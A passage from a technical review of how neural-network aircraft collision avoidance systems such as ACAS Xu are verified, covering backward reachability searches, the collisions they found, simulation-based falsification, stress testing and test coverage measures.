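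For two identical vehicles, the exact answer was already known from game theory, so Mitchell and colleagues could check their program against about 240,000 exact points. The average error was less than 3 per cent of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. Because the error can have either sign, the computed set may leave out some dangerous states. Unlike an over-approximation, it is not a proof of safety unless a margin is added.

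They also tested the method on about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland, California, with a required separation of five nautical miles. They computed the sets in advance for various speeds and turn rates, then checked whether one aircraft was inside the other's set. The method detected all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, extended the approach to two aircraft that must avoid each other in wind and reach a given region on schedule.

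The main obstacle is the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 126 points along each axis, a grid has 2 million points in three dimensions and 32 billion in five. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could study systems with up to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible.

### From the best manoeuvre to the actual one

A starting state outside the game's backward reachable set is one from which some manoeuvre avoids the collision. The installed system may still choose a different manoeuvre. To study that system, Lin and colleagues replace the free choice of u with the controller's own output:

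$$H(x, \nabla V) = \min_{d,\,e}\; \nabla V \cdot f\bigl(x, \pi(x+e), d\bigr)$$

Here π is the controller and e is the error in the state it receives. The formula no longer has a maximum over the ownship's actions, because the controller determines them. If the controller is simple enough to compute the minimum exactly, the calculation also gives the worst errors and disturbances. Together with the starting state, these form a counterexample. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues bound its possible outputs instead, and the resulting set may be too large. One of their examples is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and uses a camera to follow the centreline.

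The search also has to restrict the intruder's motion, because a fast intruder that can turn freely would make the backward set too large to show much about the avoidance system. Bak and Tran therefore assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also assumed that the system has perfect measurements and that the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly.

### The search through the ACAS Xu networks

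The aircraft's motion is easy to compute backwards by one second. While the turn rate is constant, position and velocity change by a linear formula, and the reverse formula is linear too. Bak and Tran store each set of states in a form equivalent to the star sets described earlier, so these steps add no wrapping error.

The networks are harder to reverse, because many different states can produce the same advisory. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by changing the system so that it rounds the position, heading and speeds to the middle of a cell before a network runs. With cells 500 feet wide, for example, an intruder 10,120 feet to the east and one 10,400 feet to the east both count as 10,250 feet east. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, so the program can run it on each one.

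By symmetry, the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east at the moment of collision. The remaining possibilities make up the first set of cells:

| Quantity at the collision | Cell size | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship position | 500 ft in each direction | 4 |
| Ownship speed | 100 ft/s | 11 |
| Intruder speed | 100 ft/s | 12 |
| Ownship heading | 1.5° | 240 |
| Advisory in force | – | 5 |
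| Flying level, or losing vertical separation | – | 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives 1,267,200 cells. For each one, the program repeats these steps:

1. It runs the motion back one second under the advisory in force, which gives a set of possible earlier states.
2. It lists every rounded state that overlaps this set.
3. For each rounded state and each of the five possible previous advisories, it runs the corresponding network.
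4. It keeps the states in which the network issues the advisory used in step 1 and discards the rest.
5. If a remaining state lies beyond 60,760 feet, it reports a path from a valid start to a collision. Otherwise it returns to step 1 with the states it kept.

Suppose the ownship is in a strong right turn when the aircraft collide. One second earlier, it was pointing 3 degrees further left. If the network would have issued a weak right turn in that earlier state, this path could not have happened, so the program drops it. A cell is safe once no earlier states remain. In theory, a path could continue backwards forever without reaching a valid start, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

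### Two guarantees

The search is *sound*, meaning that if it finds every cell safe, the rounded system has no collision path that starts beyond 60,760 feet. Any such path would end in one of the cells. The state one second earlier would be in the set from step 1, and the network would issue the right advisory there, so the program would keep that state. The same holds for every earlier second, so the program would trace the path back to its start.

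If the search does find a path, Bak and Tran pick a starting state from it and replay the encounter with the original networks. If that run is safe, they halve the cell sizes and search again. They prove that this process is *complete*, meaning that it ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original one.

The proof of completeness assumes that the failure lies within a small ball of starting states that all receive the same advisories and all end in an NMAC. Running these encounters forward gives a region of collision states with non-zero volume, and cells that keep shrinking must eventually fit inside it. Without such a ball, the process must still end because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, but that could take impractically long.

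A search that is complete in this sense may still not show whether the original networks are safe. The rounded system may pass because rounding removed a collision that can still occur in the original.

### Four collisions

The search found collisions in the rounded system in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. With the original networks, the aircraft also collided from the same starting states. Because the sensors, pilot and intruder all behave ideally in this model, noise or a late response cannot have caused the collisions.

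Bak and Tran published full second-by-second records of four collisions. The starting states also allow a simple calculation of what would have happened if the ownship had flown straight on:

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Closest distance with the networks | If the ownship flies straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crosses from the left | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | 490 ft |
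| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | 4,260 ft |
| Fast ownship, losing vertical separation | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft when vertical separation is lost | 56,000 ft at the same moment |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | 75 ft |

The crossing encounter led Bak and Tran to suggest a longer range, but the direction of the turn also matters. The ownship turns right until it is flying almost parallel to the intruder and in front of it, so the intruder catches up. A weak left turn held from the moment the intruder came within range would have left about 2,700 feet between them.

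The tail chase is clearly the system's fault. The intruder is 54,540 feet (more than ten miles) behind and on course to pass at a safe distance when the system starts a right turn. The turn lasts for most of a minute and takes the ownship back across the intruder's path.

The system also creates the danger in the encounter with the fast ownship. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds, 4,700 feet apart horizontally and still at different altitudes. Instead, the ownship turns right for more than a minute and is still close to the intruder when the vertical separation runs out. It breaks the 500-foot limit by only 1.5 feet, so the set of starting states that lead to this failure may be very small.

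In the encounter with the slow intruder, the aircraft are on a collision course, and the system responds with a long left turn. Sixteen seconds before the closest recorded distance, it switches to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder is almost directly behind, and the angle to it changes from −179.3 to +179.4 degrees. The intruder's direction has changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the network's input has jumped by nearly 359. Bak and Tran consider this jump, known as *angle wrap*, a likely cause of the collision.

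Two further checks support a more limited version of that explanation. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, it would have passed about 700 feet from the intruder, so the switch caused the NMAC. However, the angle also wraps in the other three records, where the advisory stays the same. A wrap is therefore dangerous only in some states, and nobody has shown what this network would have advised if the angle had not wrapped.

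### A proof for fast ownships

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried the speed restriction mentioned earlier. They proved that the rounded system is safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flies at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof used cells of 250 feet in position and 50 feet per second in speed. This made 3.7 million cases, which took the server about 32 minutes to check.

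The proof does not extend to slightly lower ownship speeds. With the original networks, searching with smaller cells found a collision at 964.1 feet per second. Requiring a slow intruder instead of a fast ownship did not rule out collisions either, since one occurred with the intruder at 390 feet per second.

With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, the search proved all 38,400 cells safe in 60.6 seconds, or about two hours of processor time if all 128 virtual processors were busy. The forward proof for HorizontalCAS at the same speeds took 227 hours, even though its networks are smaller. The two proofs cover different systems. Rounding also explains much of the difference in time, because the backward search only has to run the networks, not bound their outputs.

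### 150 million random encounters

Bak and Tran then tested whether ordinary simulation would have found the same failures. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and another 100 with decreasing vertical separation. Each encounter began between 60,760 and 63,160 feet apart, with angles and speeds drawn at random from the full operating domain.

| | Equal altitude | Losing vertical separation |
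|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Average ownship speed in the collisions | 133.4 ft/s | 175.4 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found backwards | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

At equal altitude, about 11 in a million runs ended in a collision. With decreasing vertical separation, there were only about seven collisions in 150 million runs. A random start in that case must also have the right amount of time until vertical separation is lost, so failures are much harder to find by chance.

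The paper describes most of the equal-altitude failures as a slow intruder meeting a fast ownship, but its numbers show the opposite, with an average intruder speed of 997.8 feet per second. One of the printed figures must also be wrong, because the paper gives the intruder speeds a minimum of 927.6 and a standard deviation of 147.5, but speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 119. The speed of the slowest intruder in the simulated collisions is therefore unclear. The ownship speeds do not have this problem and are enough to show that simulation missed the fast cases.

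Random simulation estimates how often failures occur for a given distribution of starting states, while the backward search finds failures no matter how rare they are. The collision at 964.1 feet per second shows that a failure exists at that speed, but it doesn't show that the failure would matter in real traffic.

### What the proof leaves open

The safety proof for fast ownships applies only to the rounded system. Rounding can change the advisory near a decision boundary, and one different advisory can change the rest of the encounter, so aircraft using the original networks might still collide at those speeds. Engineers could make the proof apply by flying the rounded system. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance only slightly in most cases.

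The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,200 feet per second, two aircraft cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision circle in less than half a second, so an NMAC could begin and end between two checks. The proof would still catch many such cases, because the starting states include the same encounter shifted by half a second, which puts the aircraft inside the circle at a check. But it could miss some, because the shift also changes when the system chooses its advisories. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets slightly, as other reachability methods do, would cover the time between checks.

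The real collisions depend on the particular networks, which are compressed versions of an early prototype, but not on rounding. A check that finds the aircraft within 500 feet is enough to establish an NMAC.

### Newer backward methods

Rounding works for ACAS Xu because its networks have few inputs. For larger controllers, researchers try to calculate backward sets without changing the system. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that no scalable algorithm calculates these sets directly, so current methods find either a larger set that contains the backward set or a smaller set within it.

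Even an outer bound can require dividing the state space into many cells. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) includes an example of a quadrotor with six state variables. When the state space was divided evenly, the safety proof needed at least five cells per variable, or 15,625 in total.

When disturbances are possible, a backward search can produce two different sets. Suppose disturbances make a robot's steps vary from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, and a zone extends from 5 to 6 metres along its path. The robot *must* land in the zone on its next step if it is between 4.2 and 4.8 metres, and it *may* land there from anywhere between 3.8 and 5.2 metres. A safety proof has to use the wider range if the zone is a hazard, while a proof of arrival has to use the narrower one if the zone is the robot's goal.

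Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) calculate both sets in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. For the wider set, their program finds the lowest and highest values of each state variable from which one step could reach the hazard. These values form a box. The program can bound the network more tightly within this smaller box, so it repeats the calculation until the box barely shrinks. For the narrower set, it proposes a box inside the wider one and uses forward analysis to confirm that every state in the box reaches the goal.

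Akinwande and colleagues then combine the two directions, following the initial set forward for most of the encounter and the collision states backward for the last few steps. The system is safe if the forward sets never touch the collision states and the last forward set does not overlap any of the backward ones. In a car problem with 50 steps, they ran 47 forward and 3 backward, because a backward step usually takes more computing. They report better performance than with forward analysis alone. Their three test systems have at most six state variables, and none is an encounter between two aircraft.

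*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses networks whose neurons apply polynomials written so that the largest and smallest coefficients directly bound the output. Its program calculates inner and outer bounds together and splits the input region where this should tighten them most. It can handle much larger networks, including a copy of part of a small language model.

Albool and Shoukry prove their bounds for the polynomial networks and test, but do not prove, how closely these match the originals. The ACAS Xu networks use ordinary neurons, so analyzing them this way would require a polynomial copy of each one. As with rounding, a proof for the copies would not cover the original networks.

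## What can simulation say about starting states that were not run?

Most of the proofs and reachability results so far rely on strong assumptions, such as an intruder that flies straight, perfect sensors or a pilot who always complies. A simulator doesn't need these assumptions and can run the complete avoidance software with tracking errors, slow pilots and intruders that manoeuvre. But each run covers only one starting state and one course of events. To learn about other starting states, engineers either treat the runs as a random sample and estimate how often the system fails, or use the results of earlier runs to search for a failure.

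### Encounter models and the risk ratio

A random sample needs a rule for how often each starting state should come up. For aircraft, an *encounter model* supplies this rule. Katz and colleagues explain that engineers built the models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They picked out the encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks, which record how the probability of each variable depends on the others. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce unrealistic encounters. A simulation campaign then has four steps:

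1. The first network draws a starting state for both aircraft.
2. The second network draws how their motion changes from one moment to the next, which gives two complete flight paths.
3. The simulator runs the encounter without the avoidance system and again with it.
4. Engineers count the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in each set of runs.

The *risk ratio* compares the two counts:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

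TCAS cuts the risk by an estimated factor of 8 with one equipped aircraft and 62 with two, which correspond to risk ratios of about 0.12 and 0.016.

The model samples both flight paths together for aircraft under air traffic control, because the controller's instructions link them, but samples each path separately and then combines them for aircraft that fly visually. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data on new types of aircraft for either approach, so experts have to supply the probabilities. The risk ratio then partly reflects the experts' judgement of which starting states are common.

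A system can cause some NMACs even while it reduces the total, and if those are rare, they barely change the risk ratio. Suppose that a model generates a million encounters, of which 3,000 end in an NMAC without the system and 300 with it, for a risk ratio of 0.10. Suppose also that a defect is then added to the system, so that it always turns a safe encounter into an NMAC when the encounter starts in one small region, which the model draws once in 100,000 encounters. The defect adds about 10 NMACs and raises the ratio to 0.103. A count of 300 typically varies by about 17 either way by chance, so the extra 10 do not stand out.

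Engineers can find the 10 cases by running the same random draws with and without the system. Totals also do not show whether two systems fail in the same encounters. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the ACAS Xu networks and the table had almost equal numbers of NMACs, but these could have occurred in nearly the same encounters or in largely different ones.

### How rare failures stay hidden

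If the failing starts have a total probability of p, the chance that N independent runs miss all of them is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Bak and Tran's random encounters with decreasing vertical separation give a realistic value of p, the chance of a collision in one run. They averaged 0.07 collisions per batch of 1.5 million runs, so p is about 4.7 in 100 million. The chance of seeing at least one collision is about 7 per cent in one batch (1 − e^(−0.07)), 50 per cent in ten batches, and 95 per cent in about 43 batches, or 64 million runs. A team that ran only one batch would therefore probably see no failure in a system that has some. The rate is uncertain because it rests on about seven collisions, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.14 per batch.

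The same formula shows what a run of successes establishes. Setting the chance of no failures to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 1.5 million runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 2 in a million. If the rate were higher, at least 95 out of 100 sets of 1.5 million runs would contain a failure. The true rate in this example is about 43 times lower than the bound, but not zero. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a failure.

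A failing region can be wide in every input and still be a tiny fraction of all possible starting states. If it covers 1 per cent of the range of each of five inputs, it occupies one part in 10 billion of the whole set. A batch of 1.5 million uniformly random starts has a 0.015 per cent chance of including at least one start in that region.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that generated the starts. Suppose a test campaign draws the sideways offset between two aircraft evenly from a range of 10,000 feet, but real aircraft on the same airway stay in one 100-foot band of that range. Starts in that band are 100 times as common in traffic as in the tests. If the failures lie there, a bound of 2 in a million in simulation allows a rate of 2 in 10,000 in flight. The campaign gives no bound for starts it could never draw.

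Flight tests are too few to fill this gap. The team developing ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if these had been random draws and none had failed, they would only have shown a failure rate below about 1 per cent. Katz and colleagues say the team used the data partly to update and validate its simulation tools. If a simulator matches the flown encounters, its results for the millions of unflown ones are more credible.

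*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a rare failure rate. It draws dangerous starts more often than the encounter model would and gives each one less weight to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{fail}(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here fail(x) is 1 if the run from x fails and 0 otherwise, p is the encounter model's probability, and q is the probability used for the tests. Suppose a failing region comes up once in a million draws from the model but once in a hundred from q. Then 10,000 runs from q produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated failure probability is about one in a million. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no failures in 10,000 runs.

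The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of q. If q is very small in one of the failing regions, the runs will probably miss that region, and the estimate will look precise but be too low. The *cross-entropy method* adjusts q in rounds, moving it towards the starts that came closest to failure. This helps engineers who don't know where the failures are, although the early rounds can concentrate on one region and miss another.

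### Searching for the smallest miss distance

*Falsification* searches for a single counterexample instead of estimating a failure rate. It needs a score of how close a run came to failure, and the smallest distance between the vehicles is a natural choice. An optimisation program then picks each new run to make that distance smaller.

Thedchanamoorthy (2013), in *Optimisation-Based Verification Process of Obstacle Avoidance Systems for Unmanned Vehicles*, a Loughborough University thesis, compared this approach with random sampling. In the hardest of four initial cases, a wheeled robot avoids a moving obstacle while eight quantities vary within set limits. They include the robot's mass, friction and wheel slip, and the error in the measured position of the obstacle. With nominal values, the robot stays 7.67 metres from the obstacle:

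| Method | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random runs | 6.43 m |
| Genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best runs so far | 5.88 m |
| DIRECT, which repeatedly divides the ranges into smaller boxes | 5.87 m |

The genetic algorithm outperformed 5,000 random runs with only about 2,000 runs (20 candidates over 100 generations), so outperforming random search did not require a larger budget. DIRECT also outperformed the random runs, but it used 8,751 runs.

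In the worst case, all eight quantities appear to be at a limit of their range, which helps explain why random sampling did badly. A random run has a one in 100 million chance of putting all eight in the tenth of their range nearest the worst limit. Running only the 256 combinations of upper and lower limits would have found this case with less effort than any of the methods. But testing only the limits doesn't work in general. For an unmanned aircraft avoiding a static obstacle, the worst case had a high mass but middling values of two aerodynamic coefficients.

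In the other three cases, random sampling came within 10 centimetres of the optimisation results. For the aircraft with the static obstacle, 5,000 random runs found a distance of 27.58 metres, less than the 27.75 metres that one optimisation program found with a small sample. With a larger sample, the same program found 27.49 metres. In all four cases, the smallest distance found was greater than the required safety radius.

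These tests did not vary the starting positions, although an error in the obstacle's measured position has a similar effect on the manoeuvre. The method extends easily to starting states, but its guarantee may not hold there. Thedchanamoorthy recommends DIRECT because it eventually finds the smallest value of any continuous function. But the smallest distance can jump at a decision boundary, as in van Beek's simulations, so it isn't always a continuous function of the starting state. An optimiser that relies on neighbouring starts giving similar results can miss a narrow dip in separation next to such a jump.

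An optimiser may also return an encounter that no system could survive, such as an obstacle that appears one metre ahead of a fast car. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, Althoff and Lutz instead score situations by how much room the car has left to avoid a collision, and search for those with little room. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it can only brake, an obstacle 26 metres ahead is a much more useful test than one 24 metres ahead, which it could not avoid.

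### Searching for the likeliest failure

A counterexample is of limited interest if it requires an absurd run of bad luck. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore searches for the most probable failure. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the intruder's accelerations and the sensor errors. It earns a reward for causing an NMAC and loses points for improbable disturbances. In effect, it tries to solve

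$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(d_t) \quad\text{subject to an NMAC}$$

where d_t is the disturbance at time t.

If each disturbance follows a normal distribution, one that is z standard deviations from the average reduces the sum of log-likelihoods by z²/2. If a single disturbance of four standard deviations causes a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the sum falls by 8. If four disturbances of one standard deviation each also cause an NMAC, the sum falls by only 2, which makes this second failure about 400 times as likely. The search should therefore return the series of small disturbances, which an engineer who tries one extreme value at a time would miss.

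Katz and colleagues list aircraft collision avoidance among the first applications of the method. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* extends it to find likely failures with fewer simulations, which matters when the simulator is detailed and slow. The program can choose the starting state, among other quantities, using probabilities from the encounter model. Any error in that model then affects the search, which can also stop at one likely failure without finding others.

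### Searching for the boundary

The boundary between two kinds of outcome is often the most useful target when studying sensitivity to the starting state. Nearly identical starts on either side of this boundary lead to different manoeuvres, or one succeeds and the other fails.

When an obstacle is directly between the robot and its target, the robot goes round the left side from a start 1 metre to the left of the central line, and round the right side from 0.8 metres to the right. A search can test the midpoint between two such starts, keep the half whose ends still lead to opposite sides, and repeat. With the earlier deadline of 10 seconds, the robot fails only from starts within 0.045 millimetres of the line, which is about 1 random start in 22,000. The halving search reaches this band in at most 16 runs, because 1.8 metres halved 16 times is 0.027 millimetres.

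The search could begin from any two starting states that led to different manoeuvres, even if neither led to a failure. But it would miss a region of failures surrounded by starting states that all lead to the same manoeuvre. It can also end at a boundary where the manoeuvres on both sides are safe.

Simple halving works along one line. When many quantities vary, the boundary is a surface, and testers need a method for choosing which parts of it to explore. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, developed one and applied it to unmanned underwater vehicles. The tester first chooses outcome criteria, such as whether the vehicle reaches its goal and whether it reaches the recovery point. These two criteria give four possible *performance modes*. The program then runs batches of simulations, fits a statistical model to the results, and picks new scenarios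 where neighbouring results differ or where it has few samples. Finally, it groups the runs by performance mode and lists pairs of similar scenarios on opposite sides of a boundary.

Random effects blur these boundaries, because the same scenario can succeed in one run and fail in the next. In repeated simulations of one underwater mission, Mullins found that small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position could greatly change when it decided to return home. Results vary most near a boundary, so repeating runs shows where outcomes are inconsistent. The team also ran scenarios from several boundaries with a real vehicle at a naval test range.

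Boundary scenarios are useful again after a software update. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) ranks test scenarios by how well they reveal changes in a system's behaviour. An update that moves a boundary slightly may leave the results of every ordinary test unchanged, but it changes the result for a starting state right beside the old boundary.

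*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes GenBo, a program that searches for starting states at which a driving network begins to misbehave. GenBo takes a drive without failures and changes the car's position, speed and orientation. The road stays the same, so any misbehavior must come from the change in the car's state. Retraining the network with the states GenBo found raised its success rate on separate tracks by as much as threefold on average.

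### When is it too late to turn?

In an aircraft encounter, one important boundary is the last moment at which a turn can still keep the aircraft the required 500 feet apart. Dunthorne, Chen and Dunnett, in *Failure Boundary Estimation For Lateral Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres*, calculate it with two nested searches. The inner search finds the smallest distance between the aircraft for a given turn start time. The outer search adjusts the start time until that distance equals 500 feet. Each point on the boundary took about half a second to compute on a laptop.

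The analysis first assumes that the ownship can turn instantly, which gives a simple limit. Suppose the ownship is on a collision course and flies at one-fifth of the intruder's speed. In a head-on encounter, a turn to either side works if it starts when the aircraft are at least 2,500 feet apart. When the intruder crosses from the left at a right angle, the ownship can wait until they are about 1,290 feet apart if it turns back to let the intruder pass ahead. To pass ahead of the intruder, it must turn by the time they are 126,000 feet (21 nautical miles) apart.

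This helps explain why the right turn failed in the crossing collision that Bak and Tran found.

Dunthorne and colleagues then added a realistic turn and compared the predicted boundary with a more detailed simulation for three pairs of speeds:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 125 m/s | 25 m/s | The latest time to turn hardly depends on the angle between the paths; the prediction is good |
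| 25 m/s | 125 m/s | The latest time depends strongly on the angle; the prediction is good |
| 75 m/s | 75 m/s | The prediction is less accurate, and from some starts the aircraft end up flying side by side |

The two aircraft fly side by side because, when their speeds are equal, the rule selects the intruder's heading. They then stay the same distance apart, and the encounter never ends.

The method assumes one simple turn and an intruder that flies straight. A single latest turning time doesn't describe the failure boundary for a system such as ACAS Xu, which can change its advisory every second, so the search would have to run the whole encounter for each starting state.

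### What coverage measures count

A simulation campaign without failures is weak evidence about starting states that were not run unless it covered the operating domain well. Several measures quantify coverage, and they count different things.

One approach is to list every combination of manoeuvres that vehicles can make at a junction, as *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* does (Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues, 2024). At a three-way junction with one lane in each direction, a vehicle can make six manoeuvres, so two vehicles have 36 combinations. In 24 of these, the vehicles' paths overlap and they could collide. The paper's program generates all 24, so the set is complete at this level of description. But each combination includes a continuous range of positions and speeds, and the program simulates it with exact paths and given speeds. A test campaign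 could therefore reach 100 per cent coverage with only 24 starting states, one for each combination.

Numerical inputs can be treated the same way by dividing their ranges into bins. Five inputs with ten bins each have 100,000 combinations, which may be too many to run. *Pairwise coverage* requires only that every pair of bins from different inputs appear together in at least one test. There are 1,000 such pairs, and each test includes 10 of them, so about 100 well-chosen tests might come close to covering them all. But the same inputs have 10,000 combinations of three bins, and 100 tests can include at most 1,000 of these. A failure that requires a particular distance, angle and heading could easily be among the 9,000 or more left untested.

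Another kind of measure describes how the samples are spread through the domain. The simplest is the total volume of balls drawn around each sample. This counts overlapping regions more than once, so 30 samples whose balls each fill 5 per cent of the domain would give a coverage of 150 per cent, even if all 30 were in the same corner. Estimates of the local density of samples avoid this problem and can show where the gaps are.

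Neither kind of measure shows whether the tests resemble real operation. Engineers check this by comparing the distribution of the test data with the one they expect in service.

### The European requirements and a test of them

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of machine learning systems to show that their data are *complete*, meaning that they cover the combinations in the operating domain, and *representative*, meaning that they follow the expected distribution. In a study from the German Aerospace Center, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that EASA's guidance does not specify how to measure these properties or how good a result has to be. They propose a method for assessing representativeness and try it on data from VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS.

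For each system, the researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. Each row records the state at one moment during an encounter, so the number of starting states is much smaller. If each run produced 500 rows, for example, there would be fewer than 4,000 starting states. The earlier experiments were not designed to produce representative data, and the researchers chose most of the expected distributions by judgement. The results therefore illustrate the method rather than assess the two avoidance systems.

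EASA suggests the chi-squared test, among others. It divides the range of a quantity into k bins and compares the count O_i in each bin with the expected count E_i:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Stefani and colleagues rejected this test because even the time to closest approach failed it, despite being almost perfectly uniform. With so many rows, the test detects differences too small to matter. Suppose that half of 100 bins contain 1 per cent too many rows and the other half 1 per cent too few. Chance alone contributes about 99 to χ², and the data fail if χ² exceeds 123. The imbalance adds 10 with 100,000 rows, so the data usually pass, but it adds 197 with 1.97 million rows, so they fail. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, but successive states from one encounter are not, so its result would be doubtful even with less data.

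The study uses two other measures instead. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the expected share P_i of each bin with the observed share Q_i:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when bins that should contain data are empty. *Cramér's V* is the square root of χ² divided by the number of rows, so it does not grow just because there are more data. Stefani and colleagues treat a divergence of 0.5 or a V of 0.4 as a failure, but these are their own limits and not EASA's:

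| System | Quantity | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Relative altitude | 89.7% | 1.038 | 0.168 |
| VerticalCAS | Ownship vertical speed | 64.4% | 1.551 | 0.236 |
| VerticalCAS | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HorizontalCAS | Distance | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| HorizontalCAS | Angle to intruder | 99.4% | 1.116 | 0.278 |
| HorizontalCAS | Relative heading | 95.3% | 1.160 | 0.556 |
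| HorizontalCAS | Intruder speed | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| HorizontalCAS | Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Relative altitude shows why covering the range is not enough. The data covered 93 per cent of the range, but most values were within 500 feet of zero, a much narrower distribution than expected. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the expected distribution may be wrong, because realistic encounters do concentrate at small altitude differences.

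Three quantities fail on divergence but are rated "good" or "moderate" on V. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins, but a calculation error may be part of the reason. When two distributions are close, the divergence should be about V²/2. For distance, V is 0.021, so the divergence should be about 0.0002, but the table gives 0.024, about a hundred times as much. The time to closest approach in HorizontalCAS shows the same gap. The figures would fit if the program had also divided V by the square root of k − 1 (about 10 for these quantities), a step that is not in the study's formula. Without that step, V for distance would be about 0.2, or "moderate" instead of "excellent", and the three quantities would fail on both measures.

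### One parameter at a time

The study compares each quantity with its expected distribution separately, so a set of tests can match every distribution perfectly and still leave out most combinations. Suppose two quantities each have ten equally likely bins, and the tests lie only on the diagonal, so that bin 1 of the first always occurs with bin 1 of the second, bin 2 with bin 2, and so on. Each quantity is uniform, every bin contains data, and the divergence and V are both zero, but the tests include only 10 of the 100 combinations. If the study's divergence were calculated for the combinations, it would be about 8, far above the limit of 0.5.

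Encounter tests can easily have this pattern. If two aircraft at equal speeds are on an exact collision course, the angle to the intruder θ fixes its relative heading:

$$\psi = 180^\circ + 2\theta$$

A campaign made up only of such encounters can include every relative heading, but only one angle to the intruder for each heading. It leaves out the encounters in which the aircraft would have passed safely, the only ones where the system could create a danger. The HorizontalCAS data came from simulated near mid-air collisions at almost equal speeds, so their starting states may lie close to these combinations of heading and angle. The assessment also leaves out the previous advisory, and the ownship's speed was the same in every HorizontalCAS run.

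Stefani and colleagues plan to check combinations in a separate completeness step, for which EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance. That check would reveal the gap in the diagonal example, where 90 of the 100 pairs are missing. With three quantities, however, full pairwise coverage can still leave out most combinations. For example, each quantity could have ten bins numbered 0 to 9, and 100 runs could cover every combination of the first two, with the third bin number set to the last digit of their sum. Every pair of bins would then occur, giving 100 per cent pairwise coverage, but 900 of the 1,000 combinations of all three would be missing.

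## What can be changed once a bad region of starting states is found?

A failure found at one starting state usually extends to a region around it. Engineers can run the system from nearby starting states to find the region's edges, and keep states from both sides as tests for the repaired system. The mildest response is to leave the system as it is and stop using it in that region. Engineers can also correct its inputs, retrain it, add a safeguard that can override it, or replace its changing advisories with one fixed manoeuvre. Any of these changes can leave nearby failures unfixed or create new ones.

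### Narrowing the operating domain

Restricting the permitted starting states guarantees safety only if a proof covers all the states that remain, and those states may be of little use. The restricted-speed proof for ACAS Xu applies only to ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard for the real system covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The proof therefore covers only about the top 1 per cent of that range.

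Someone also has to make sure that encounters begin inside the narrower domain. An aircraft can limit its own speed, but only airspace rules can limit the intruder's. Christensen and colleagues assume a class of European airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position. An intruder whose transmitter has failed is outside that domain but can still collide with the ownship.

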